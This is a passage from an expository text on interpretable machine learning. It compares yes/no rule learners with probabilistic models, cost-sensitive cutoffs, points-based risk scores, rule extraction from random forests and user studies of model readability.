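Lin and colleagues got a better ranking of people by risk from extra attributes, but accuracy does not measure that improvement. A bare rule cannot provide such a ranking because it outputs only "yes" or "no".

The 100-row table from the section on rule learning shows what goes missing. Its most accurate rule is "*p*".

| *p* | *q* | Rows | Share labelled "yes" | Rule "*p*" | Logistic regression |
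|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30 | 90% | yes | 88% |
| yes | no | 20 | 60% | yes | 63% |
| no | yes | 25 | 20% | no | 22% |
| no | no | 25 | 8% | no | 6% |

The rule gives the same answer to a group with a 90% chance of "yes" and a group with a 60% chance. A doctor might treat the first group at once and order another test for the second, but the rule does not separate them. The logistic regression does. Without a penalty on its weights, it is

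log-odds of "yes" = −2.77 + 3.28 *p* + 1.50 *q*.

The logistic regression's probabilities differ slightly from the true share of "yes" rows in each group because it has only three numbers to describe four groups. A random forest would also give four different probabilities, by averaging the shares of "yes" rows in its trees' leaves. Either model ranks the cases, which is useful to a clinic that can see only 30 of 100 patients this week. The user can also move the cutoff between "yes" and "no".

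### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose "yes" means that a patient has a disease, and that missing a case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. For a patient whose chance of disease is *r*, a "no" costs 9*r* on average and a "yes" costs 1 − *r*. A "yes" is cheaper when 9*r* is greater than 1 − *r*, which means when *r* is above 10%. The general formula, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, is

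cutoff = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

As *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) points out, this cutoff depends only on the costs, not on the data. At a cutoff of 10%, three of the four groups should get a "yes", which gives the rule "*p* or *q*".

| Rule | False alarms | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
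| *p* and *q* | 3 | 19 | 174 |
| *p* | 11 | 7 | 74 |
| *p* or *q* | 31 | 2 | 49 |
| always "yes" | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The new rule makes 33 mistakes instead of 18, yet it cuts the cost by a third. The user of the regression only has to lower the cutoff from 50% to 10%, but the user of the rule needs a different rule. Which one depends on the price of a missed case:

| A missed case costs as much as | Cheapest rule |
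|---|---|
| less than 0.11 false alarms | always "no" |
| 0.11 to 0.67 | *p* and *q* |
| 0.67 to 4 | *p* |
| 4 to 11.5 | *p* or *q* |
| more than 11.5 | always "yes" |

This is not much of a problem if the costs of each kind of error are known and stable. A program like CORELS could count each missed case nine times when it searches for the best rule list. It is a problem when two hospitals with different costs want to share a model, or when nobody has agreed on the costs yet.

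Attaching probabilities to an existing rule helps less. The answer is "yes" for 78% of the 50 rows where *p* is true and for 14% of the other 50. Both shares are above the 10% cutoff, so every row would get a "yes", at a total cost of 54. The rule puts the 20% group and the 8% group together, so no cutoff can separate them.

According to *To do or not to do* (2021), the formula also requires a calibrated model, meaning that about 10% of the cases it rates at 10% turn out to be "yes". A score that only ranks cases correctly is not enough. Common training techniques can break calibration. For example, counting every "yes" row twice to make a model find more of them roughly doubles the estimated odds, so a true 10% comes out as 18%. One remedy is to ignore the formula, try many cutoffs on validation rows and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

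### Scoring the ranking and the probabilities

ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random "yes" row above a random "no" row, with a tie counted as half. The 100-row table has 46 × 54 = 2,484 such pairs. A model that scores each group by its share of "yes" labels ties on 323 pairs and has an AUC of 0.873. The rule "*p*" makes the same decisions at a 50% cutoff, but it has only two possible scores, so it ties on 730 pairs and has an AUC of 0.822.

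AUC can also give a low score to a useful rule. It gives "*p* or *q*" only 0.691, although that rule does best when a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, object that AUC ignores the cutoff people actually use. They prefer net benefit, which is the share of all people correctly flagged minus the share wrongly flagged, with each false alarm weighted by the odds at the cutoff (1/9 for a cutoff of 10%). By this measure "*p* or *q*" scores 0.406, flagging everybody 0.400 and "*p*" 0.378.

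Log-loss measures the probabilities themselves. It is the average, over all rows, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives 0.11 and one of 10% gives 2.30. The four shares have a log-loss of 0.43, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every row the overall share of 46%. A bare rule amounts to a probability of 0% or 100%, so a single mistake makes its log-loss infinite. Programs avoid this by replacing 0 with a tiny number. With 10^−15, the rule "*p*" would have a log-loss of 6.2. With its two shares of 78% and 14% in place of the hard answers, it would have 0.47.

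In their November benchmark, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used AUC for the 30 TabArena tasks with two labels and log-loss for the eight tasks with more.

| Method | ROC AUC (higher is better) | Log-loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.850 | 0.267 |
| EBM | 0.844 | 0.299 |
| Random forest | 0.828 | 0.325 |
| FLARE, full version | 0.825 | 0.348 |
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.396 |
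| RuleFit | 0.817 | 0.461 |
| FLARE, about 32 rules | 0.794 | 0.379 |
| CART | 0.668 | 4.215 |
| RIPPER | 0.654 | labels only |
| CORELS | 0.613 | labels only |

When a program outputs only labels, its AUC is the average of the share of "yes" cases it catches and the share of "no" cases it correctly clears. A rule that catches 35% of the "yes" cases and wrongly flags 4% of the others scores about 0.655, close to RIPPER's average. Programs that minimise errors tend to have a similar pattern of few catches and few false alarms when "yes" is rare. Outputting only labels can't explain RIPPER's whole deficit, though, because RIPPER was also 11 points behind the forest on macro-F1, which ignores probabilities.

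CART does badly for a similar reason, even though a tree can output probabilities. With default settings it keeps splitting until almost every leaf contains a single label, so nearly all its probabilities are 0% or 100%. Its log-loss of 4.2 is much worse than the result of giving every label the same probability, which gives a log-loss of 1.1 on a task with three labels and 2.1 on one with eight.

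### How much the weights contribute

RuleFit and FLARE also use rules, but they add up points instead of letting one rule decide. To test how much this matters, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez took four published programs that learn rules or trees by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. They first ran each program as published on the 42 CC18 datasets. Then they turned each learned rule into a yes/no column and fitted a logistic regression to the columns. Finally, they repeated the second step with random rules, equal in number and size to the learned ones. The scores are macro-F1.

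| Program | As published | Its own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |

New weights raised the average scores of all four programs, although DR-Net's gain may be due to chance. Thirty completely random trees, with up to 960 leaves in total and a learned weight for each leaf, scored 72.2, higher than any of the four programs did even with new weights. The researchers conclude that most of a rule learner's performance comes from how it weights its rules.

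However, random rules did 5 to 14 points worse than learned ones when the number of rules was equal, so the choice of rules clearly matters when there are few. With hundreds of random regions, some are bound to be useful, and the regression gives those more weight. Ordinary logistic regression on the original columns scored 73.7 in the same benchmark, more than the random trees, so the experiment's result may have more to do with the four programs than with random rules.

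FLARE's own tests suggest that most of its performance comes from one-condition rules. A model with every possible one-condition rule, each with a learned weight, scored 74.2. Adding 20 two-condition rules found by search raised the score by 0.3 points, which could be chance. A weighted sum of one-condition rules is a logistic regression on columns cut into intervals, so these models become less like logic as they get more accurate.

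Weighted sums of rules are also harder to read than DNF rules. A reader can stop at the first true term in a DNF rule, but has to add up the points from all the rules in a weighted sum. The small FLARE model for the US census data has 35 rules, and few people could say what it does as a whole. One rule gives 3.42 points towards a *low* income for "high" capital gains, while another gives 3.94 points towards a high income for "very high" ones. A third concerns people from Scotland with little education and fairly high capital gains.

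A single prediction is easier to follow. For the 27-year-old in the earlier example, 29 of the 35 rules are true to a degree of 0.10 or less. When the researchers counted only the ten largest contributions to each decision, macro-F1 fell by 0.3 points on tables with two labels and by 2.4 points on tables with three or more.

Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that a model has the right rules. On four artificial tasks whose classes followed known "and" rules, a version of FLARE predicted perfectly whether it searched for its rules or used random ones. The searched rules included exact matches for 90% of the true "and" rules, compared with 42% for the random ones.

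### Points that a person can add up

Like logistic regression, a points score adds up weighted factors, but the sum is short enough to do by hand. Doctors and courts have used such scores for a century. CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two for a past stroke. Many clinical scores come from expert consensus rather than from data, according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026). The classical way to build one from data is to fit a regression, scale the weights and round them.

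Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can distort them badly, as Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show in *FasterRisk*. In their example, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half the attributes disappear, and the first no longer counts for more than the second. Multiplying the weights by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions. The table that converts points into probabilities then divides by 3, so the user never sees the multiplier.

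FasterRisk builds on this idea. It first finds a good logistic regression with only a few attributes, then swaps attributes to get a pool of other models that are nearly as good. For each model it tries 20 multipliers and rounds the weights one at a time, each time choosing the rounding that should harm the fit least. The user gets a whole collection of scores with weights from −5 to 5 and can pick one that makes sense. One of them estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant:

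| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 |

A total of −5 means a risk of 10.6%, 0 means 35.2% and 4 means 50%. The score's AUC on test rows was 0.853.

An older program, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the whole-number weights with the lowest log-loss. It can prove that it has found the best ones, but it is slow. On the FICO loan data, it reached its 15-minute limit for every score with more than one attribute. Liu and colleagues report that FasterRisk had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM on the test rows, even when RiskSLIM was given an hour. But a points score is not always the better format. FasterRisk's score for the mushroom data uses five features, and even its safest total carries a 1.6% chance that the mushroom is poisonous, while the four-term rule from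 Duch's group classifies every mushroom in that table correctly.

Chi and Birbil use an example that predicts serious late payment among 150,000 borrowers to show how a score relates to a rule. A previous late payment adds 9 points. Using the whole credit limit adds 10, and using part of it adds proportionally less, so half the limit adds 5. Having at least eight loans and credit lines adds 1, having a property loan subtracts 1, and being 52 or older subtracts 2.

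| Total points | Risk of serious late payment |
|---|---|
| 9 or less | 2.8% |
| 10 to 14 | 14.0% |
| 15 to 17 | 26.8% |
| 18 or 19 | 37.1% |
| 20 | 48.9% |
| 21 to 24 | 53.4% |
| 25 or more | 90.0% |

A lender who accepts risks of up to 10% flags everyone with 10 points or more. These are roughly the people who have a previous late payment and are using some of their credit limit, or who have used up all or nearly all of it. The exact amount of use depends on the three smaller items. A lender who accepts 20% flags people from 15 points, and even someone with a previous late payment is then flagged only if they are using at least half their limit. The table therefore contains six rules, one for each possible cutoff.

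How much accuracy do points cost? Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build a score from one-split trees by gradient boosting and add together the points of identical splits. They compared it with AutoScore, an established program for medical scores, over 50 random splits of each dataset. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | AutoScore | Boosted score | XGBoost |
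|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank health records | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Heart and circulation disease | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.801 |

The boosted score needed 17 rules on average, compared with 41 for AutoScore. The boosted score came within 0.025 of XGBoost on every dataset, but plain logistic regression beat it on three of the four. Its points are decimals such as 0.3 and 1.6, which take more care to add than whole numbers.

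### Curves and missing values

Additive models such as EBM gain accuracy, but people can no longer work out their predictions in their heads. In the TabArena results above, EBM outperformed the random forest on both measures. An EBM without pairs of attributes also had a higher AUC than the forest on four of Zhao and Welsch's six datasets.

Their own method, FlagGAM, adds up simple rules about single attributes, such as "bilirubin at least 5.94". If a value is missing, the rules about it contribute nothing, whereas many models need someone to fill in a typical value first. When the researchers deleted half of the test values at random on three datasets, FlagGAM's AUC fell by 0.039 on average, EBM's by 0.052, logistic regression's by 0.093 and the forest's by 0.109. FlagGAM started with a lower AUC than EBM, so the two ended up about level.

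### Declining to answer

A rule can also leave out a case on purpose. For the 100-row table, somebody could write:

*yes if p and q; no if not p; otherwise ask a person.*

This is still plain logic. It decides 80 of the 100 rows and gets 10 of them wrong, an error rate of 12.5% instead of 18%. The 20 rows it leaves undecided are the group with a 60% chance.

FERL, the fuzzy rule learner in the August study by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, does this automatically. Each rule applies to a case to some degree, and the rest of its weight counts as "undecided". Suppose 80% of a rule's training cases were "yes". If the rule applies to a new case to a degree of 0.5, it puts 0.4 on "yes" and 0.1 on "no", and leaves 0.5 undecided. The gap between "yes" and "no" is 0.3, less than the undecided part, so FERL keeps both answers. At a degree of 0.9, the gap is 0.54 and only 0.1 is undecided, so FERL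 answers "yes". With only this rule, the switch from both answers to "yes" happens at a degree of 0.625. A rule applies weakly when a value is close to its cutoff, and hardly at all when the value is far outside the range in the training data.

On the 30 datasets, the 143-rule version gave a single answer for 74% of cases on average, and its answers included the correct label 92% of the time. Its single answers were therefore wrong at most about 11% of the time (8 of every 74), compared with about 17% when it had to answer every case.

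The study also measured how well each model's confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. It ranked the cases by confidence, calculated the error rate on the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averaged the results. If a model's confidence were useless, this average would equal its ordinary error rate.

| Method | Error on all cases | Average error, most confident first |
|---|---|---|
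| CART | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| FERL, 6 rules | 22.2% | 17.3% |
| FERL, 43 rules | 20.8% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 18.9% | 10.6% |
| FERL, 143 rules | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| Random forest | 13.4% | 6.3% |

CART's confidence scores were almost useless for separating its safe predictions from its doubtful ones. A set of six rules did slightly better, and logistic regression did far better, even though its error rate was similar to CART's. A small set of rules can assign only a few levels of confidence, so many cases of different difficulty get the same one.

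Declining to answer helps only if someone else can do better with the case. For the 20 rows where *p* is true and *q* is not, a person who sees only *p* and *q* would still be wrong at least 40% of the time. Referring these cases to that person is useful if they can order another test or ask the applicant a question.

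## What does reading the rule tell you?

One bank might use a short rule to decide who gets a loan, while another might use a random forest and publish a short rule that describes the forest's decisions. Even if the two rules are identical, a refused applicant can learn the exact reason for the refusal from the first bank's rule, but only what usually leads to a refusal from the second's.

### Turning a forest into rules

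*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of turning a forest into something a person can read. They include programs that extract rules from the forest's trees and programs that fit a simpler model to the forest's predictions.

Each path through a tree is an if-then rule, so the toy forest for the eight loans, with three trees of three paths each, contains nine rules, one of which appears twice. inTrees, an extraction program, scores such rules on the training rows and builds a rule list from the best ones. It prefers the rule with the lowest error rate, then the one that covers more rows, then the one with fewer conditions. After each choice it removes the rows that the rule covers and scores the other rules again. On the loan table it would go like this:

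1. "If guarantor, then repaid" is right about all four borrowers it covers. The other error-free rules cover only two borrowers each, so this one comes first.
2. Four borrowers remain, none with a guarantor. "If no steady income, then not repaid" is wrong about half the borrowers it covers in the full table, but it is right about both of those it still covers. It beats two equally good rules because it has only one condition.
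3. The last two borrowers both have a steady income, but only the one with savings repaid. "If steady income and savings, then repaid" separates them, and the default for everyone else is "not repaid". (Other rules tie with this one, and any of them would lead to the same predictions.)

The finished list gives every possible applicant the same label as the forest. Forests with hundreds of trees can rarely be reduced to a short list that matches them exactly. inTrees also doesn't try to match the forest's votes, because it scores its rules against the real labels.

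SIRUS instead selects rules by how often they recur across trees. It grows its own forest, in which numeric cuts may fall only at certain quantiles, such as a column's deciles, so the same path turns up in many trees. It keeps the most frequent paths, drops redundant ones and combines the rest in a weighted sum. With default settings, this produces about ten rules with at most two conditions each. To describe an existing forest, an analyst trains SIRUS on that forest's predictions instead of the real labels.

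Other programs that learn trees, rules or weighted sums can produce surrogates in the same way, and Jaakkola and colleagues point out that their counting method could too.

A surrogate's agreement with the forest does not determine the surrogate's accuracy. Suppose there are two possible labels, the forest labels 86% of cases correctly, and the surrogate agrees with it on 90%. On the other 10%, exactly one of them is right. The surrogate's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 76%, if the forest is right every time they differ, to 96%, if the surrogate is right every time.

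### Which method comes closest to the forest?

Mairhöfer and colleagues tested the methods on 67 public datasets and 11 artificial tasks. For each, they grew a forest of 500 trees and limited most of the readable models to roughly nine splits or conditions. They also stopped the forest's trees from splitting small groups, so these forests were coarser than usual and probably easier to imitate.

Only six of the 12 methods could handle the 39 classification datasets. SIRUS was not one of them, because its software accepts only two classes, coded as numbers, and only three of the datasets had that form.

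| Method | What it produces | Splits or conditions, artificial tasks | Result on the 39 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| inTrees | rule list from the forest's own paths | 5 to 9 | best average rank for agreement with the forest and for macro-F1 |
| CTree | tree fitted to the forest's predictions, with splits chosen by significance tests | 5 to 9 | second for agreement |
| OC-CART | CART tree fitted to the forest's predictions | 5 to 9 | third for agreement |
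| RuleFit | weighted sum fitted to the forest's predictions | 5 to 9 | second for macro-F1, but failed on some datasets, including tic-tac-toe |
| ART | new tree that uses similar attributes to the forest | 2 to 5 | smallest |
| MRT | the forest's most typical tree | 25 to 76 | closest to the forest in the attributes it uses |

inTrees even had a better average rank for macro-F1 than an ordinary decision tree trained directly on the real labels. But ranks show only the order of the methods. First place for agreement could mean a match on 98% of cases or on 80%, so anyone who publishes such a list should measure and report its agreement on their own data.

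One artificial task is the hallway light again, with only 100 training rows and the two switches hidden among 18 irrelevant columns. RuleFit's predictions came closest to the forest's, but it used rather different attributes. inTrees and ART used only the two switches. The typical tree used both switches and also most of the irrelevant columns, so someone reading it would have learned mostly noise. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching a forest's predictions is not enough to explain it.

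Brakke (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests Through Post-Hoc Rule Extraction*, merged and pruned the paths of a forest and cut its complexity by 67% on average, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The remaining third can still contain hundreds of rules. A practical obstacle is that the main archive of R packages removed both inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 because nobody had fixed the problems its automatic checks found.

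If a rule list extracted from a forest is accurate enough, it can replace the forest. The list then describes the classifier exactly, because it is what makes the decisions.

### An exact reason for one prediction

A forest can also have exact explanations, if each covers a single case. According to Jaakkola and colleagues, most logic-based research on explanation concerns single predictions. A common form of explanation is a set of the case's attribute values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. In the toy loan forest, "guarantor" alone is an exact explanation of why the forest predicted "repaid" for the ninth applicant.

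These explanations can be much shorter than a rule for the whole forest. The ten-tree forest for five warning signs predicts "yes" when at least three signs are present, which takes 30 literals as a DNF rule. But for a patient with exactly three signs, those three are a complete explanation. For a patient with all five, any three are enough, so there are ten exact explanations and no reason to prefer one.

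Explanations are not always short. If the label depends on whether an odd number of five switches are up, every explanation has to mention all five. With 50 columns, an explanation could have as many as 50 parts, one for each attribute. Checking an explanation can also be slow. If it leaves out 20 yes/no attributes, there are about a million ways to fill them in, and the forest must give the same answer for all of them. Solvers can avoid trying them one by one, but large forests are still harder to check than a single tree.

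### Is a shorter rule easier to use?

Researchers usually measure readability by counting a model's parts. Billa and colleagues, for example, used the number of nonzero weights and the size of trees, because many other aspects of interpretability depend on subjective human judgment.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave online participants invented rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each line paired a DNF condition with a group of foods or medicines. Participants had to recommend a food or medicine, check a recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer. Of 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

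The table shows how each change to the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's answer | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Writing concepts out in the lines instead of naming them | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |
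| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 seconds | +1.9 seconds |

A new concept is a single term for a combination of conditions, such as "windy and rainy". Adding one slowed participants as much as adding five or six lines. Participants were faster when the rules repeated the combination in full, even though this made the lines longer. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each defined a concept.

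Longer rules took longer to use, as their line counts would suggest, but the effect was small and its statistical support is uneven. The p-values for length pass the study's strict threshold only for medicines, although the study's text reports the effect for recipes. Repetition had no significant effect. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The type of question mattered more. Working out the effect of a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than making a recommendation, and people got it wrong more often.

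The layout of a rule matters too. Lage and colleagues cite a credit scoring experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in which people preferred decision tables to other formats and used them more accurately. A decision table lists the outcome for each combination of conditions, so the loan rule could need eight entries instead of one line. The table would then seem less readable if we judged readability by counting entries. Lage and colleagues also cite Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016), who found that people described what a set of rules does faster and more accurately when the rules had no order than when they formed a rule list.

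*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure that takes order into account. It is the average number of conditions a reader must check per case, including those of the earlier rules in a list that did not apply. Take two orders of the loan rule:

- If guarantor, yes; otherwise, if steady income and savings, yes; otherwise no.
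- If steady income and savings, yes; otherwise, if guarantor, yes; otherwise no.

Both lists have three conditions and give identical answers. With the guarantor first, four of the eight borrowers in the table need one check and four need three, an average of 2.0. With the guarantor second, two borrowers need two checks and six need three, an average of 2.75. The longer list that inTrees would produce also averages 2.0. On ten real datasets, a program that condenses boosted trees into a rule list tended to produce the fewest rules but scored worse on the average number of checks than programs with more rules. The study did not test this measure on people.

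### Rules or weights?

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with weighted sums in an experiment with 340 people. A neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. (The mushroom table is larger than the 8,124-row one described earlier.) One group saw a small tree as a surrogate for the network, another saw a list of weights, and a third saw both. Participants predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the surrogate in view and sometimes from memory. The researchers chose the cases so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them.

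| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, surrogate in view | 78.7% correct | 65.6% correct |
| Wine, from memory | 63.9% correct | 72.3% correct |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and following the surrogate perfectly would give 90%. People who could see the tree fell about 11 points short of 90%. People also found trees hard to remember. On mushrooms, accuracy with the tree dropped from 78.7% to 63.9% when it was out of view, while people who had seen weights did about as well without them. In a preliminary study with 24 students, some recalled the wrong cutoff or forgot which attribute came next.

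The better format depended on the data. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage on mushrooms partly to the less linear pattern in that table and partly to a slightly smaller tree. A fully visible model can be useless if its format doesn't match the pattern in the data. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a diagonal boundary between two numbers, such as a comparison of income and spending, which a tree breaks into many if-then rules. It argues that these rules are as informative to a person as a neural network's weights.

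Model size made no significant difference in this experiment, where trees had two or three levels and weighted sums had three or six attributes. Perhaps all the models were small enough to follow, or the groups of participants were too small to reveal a difference. The participants were also a selected group, since another 300 people had failed the initial comprehension questions.

Readers' professional backgrounds may also affect which version of a model they prefer. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a model for loans and for online fraud. Whichever version people saw, they correctly answered between 92% and 100% of questions about how a condition affected the prediction. Their preferences varied much more. People who work in finance and risk chose a directional rule in 57% of cases and the points-based versions in 29%, while AI researchers chose the points-based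 versions in 72% of cases and the directional rule in 18%.

### Do readable models help people catch mistakes?

One reason to want a readable model is that a person can overrule it when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two attributes or eight, and participants saw either the prediction alone or the weights as well. Everyone saw the same apartments, and for nearly all of them the models gave the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

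People who saw the weights of the two-attribute model were best at guessing its predictions. This is the clearest case in which the number of attributes matched how well people did. People who saw all eight weights did worse than those who saw none.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple model followed it no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-attribute model, although following it exactly would have improved their estimates. The last apartment was a deliberate test, an invented home with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who could not. A repeat with lower prices gave the same result.

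The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

These models were regressions that predict prices, so the results may not carry over fully to yes/no rules. But the remedy would be easy to copy, because the counting method of Jaakkola and colleagues already records how many training rows share each combination of answers. It could print that number next to each prediction, and users would know from a zero that there is no evidence for the rule's answer on that combination.

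### Convincing is not the same as usable

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked whether people find shorter rules more convincing. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on learned rules from four subject areas. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two areas people preferred longer ones.

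Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to biases in human judgment. In the conjunction fallacy, people rate a detailed description as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, though it can't be. People also tend to ignore how many cases support a claim. A rule with five conditions that was right on three rows out of three can therefore seem better than a rule with one condition that was right on 95 out of 100.

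They distinguish three properties that are often all called "interpretability". A model is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, justifiable if it fits what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. The model "the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones" is easy to apply but contradicts what people know about weather. A rule that always predicts the most common label is also easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation. The number of conditions in a rule relates mainly to comprehensibility. Clerks who apply a loan rule by hand need a short one, but a refused customer might find a longer one more persuasive, even if the extra conditions don't make it more accurate.

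Pazzani and colleagues (2001) found that experts accept rules more readily when each attribute counts in the expected direction. For example, a lender who expects a higher income never to hurt an applicant would probably be more willing to accept a rule that meets this expectation. A rule's length does not show whether its attributes count in the expected direction.

### What a readable rule does not give

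A rule does not show what causes the label. One of the short rules for bank marketing predicts that customers will accept an offer if the call lasts at least 767 seconds. Interested customers probably have longer calls because they ask more questions. A manager who thought long calls caused acceptance might tell staff to keep customers on the phone.

The same caution applies to people who want a different decision. If the lender follows the loan rule, an applicant who finds a guarantor will get a "yes". But the table can't show whether having a guarantor makes the applicant more likely to repay, because it may be that only people with reliable friends can find one.

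If the rule is a surrogate, even meeting its conditions may not get you a "yes". Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked participants to change one attribute so that the neural network's prediction would flip. On wine, people who had seen the tree succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% of the time for people who had seen weights. People with the tree tended to make small changes, probably just enough to cross one of its cutoffs. But the tree's cutoffs differed from the network's, so the network's prediction often stayed the same. A bank that publishes a surrogate could likewise mislead customers into meeting a target that does not change its decision.

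The conditions in a rule may also mean little to the person reading it. The rule learned from the colon tissue data was "*p*₁ or *p*₂", where each condition concerns the activity of one gene out of 2,000. The rule is short, but only a specialist could tell whether it makes biological sense. Median cuts are hard to interpret because "above the median" means above the median of the training rows. The same patient could be above it in a table from a general practice and below it in one from a cancer clinic. A reader needs the actual cutoff, its unit and some idea of what is normal.

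Exact cutoffs can be puzzling too. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* objects to a rule for German credit that splits loans at 10,841.5, because nobody can tell why the program chose that value. A different program, mentioned earlier, cut what is presumably the same column at 10,876. The similar cutoffs suggest that something in the data changes near those values, but the change may come from only a handful of unusual loans.

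Finally, a single printed rule doesn't show which other rules would have done about as well. The members of a Rashomon set can be almost equally accurate while using different attributes, and programs often return a different rule when the training rows change. Suppose the people with a guarantor in a lender's records were exactly those who had been customers for at least ten years. "Guarantor" and "customer for ten years" would then be equally good rules on those records, and the program might choose between them by column order. A new applicant with a guarantor but no history with the lender would get a loan under one rule and be refused under the other. Someone reading the chosen rule could not tell that the choice had been arbitrary.
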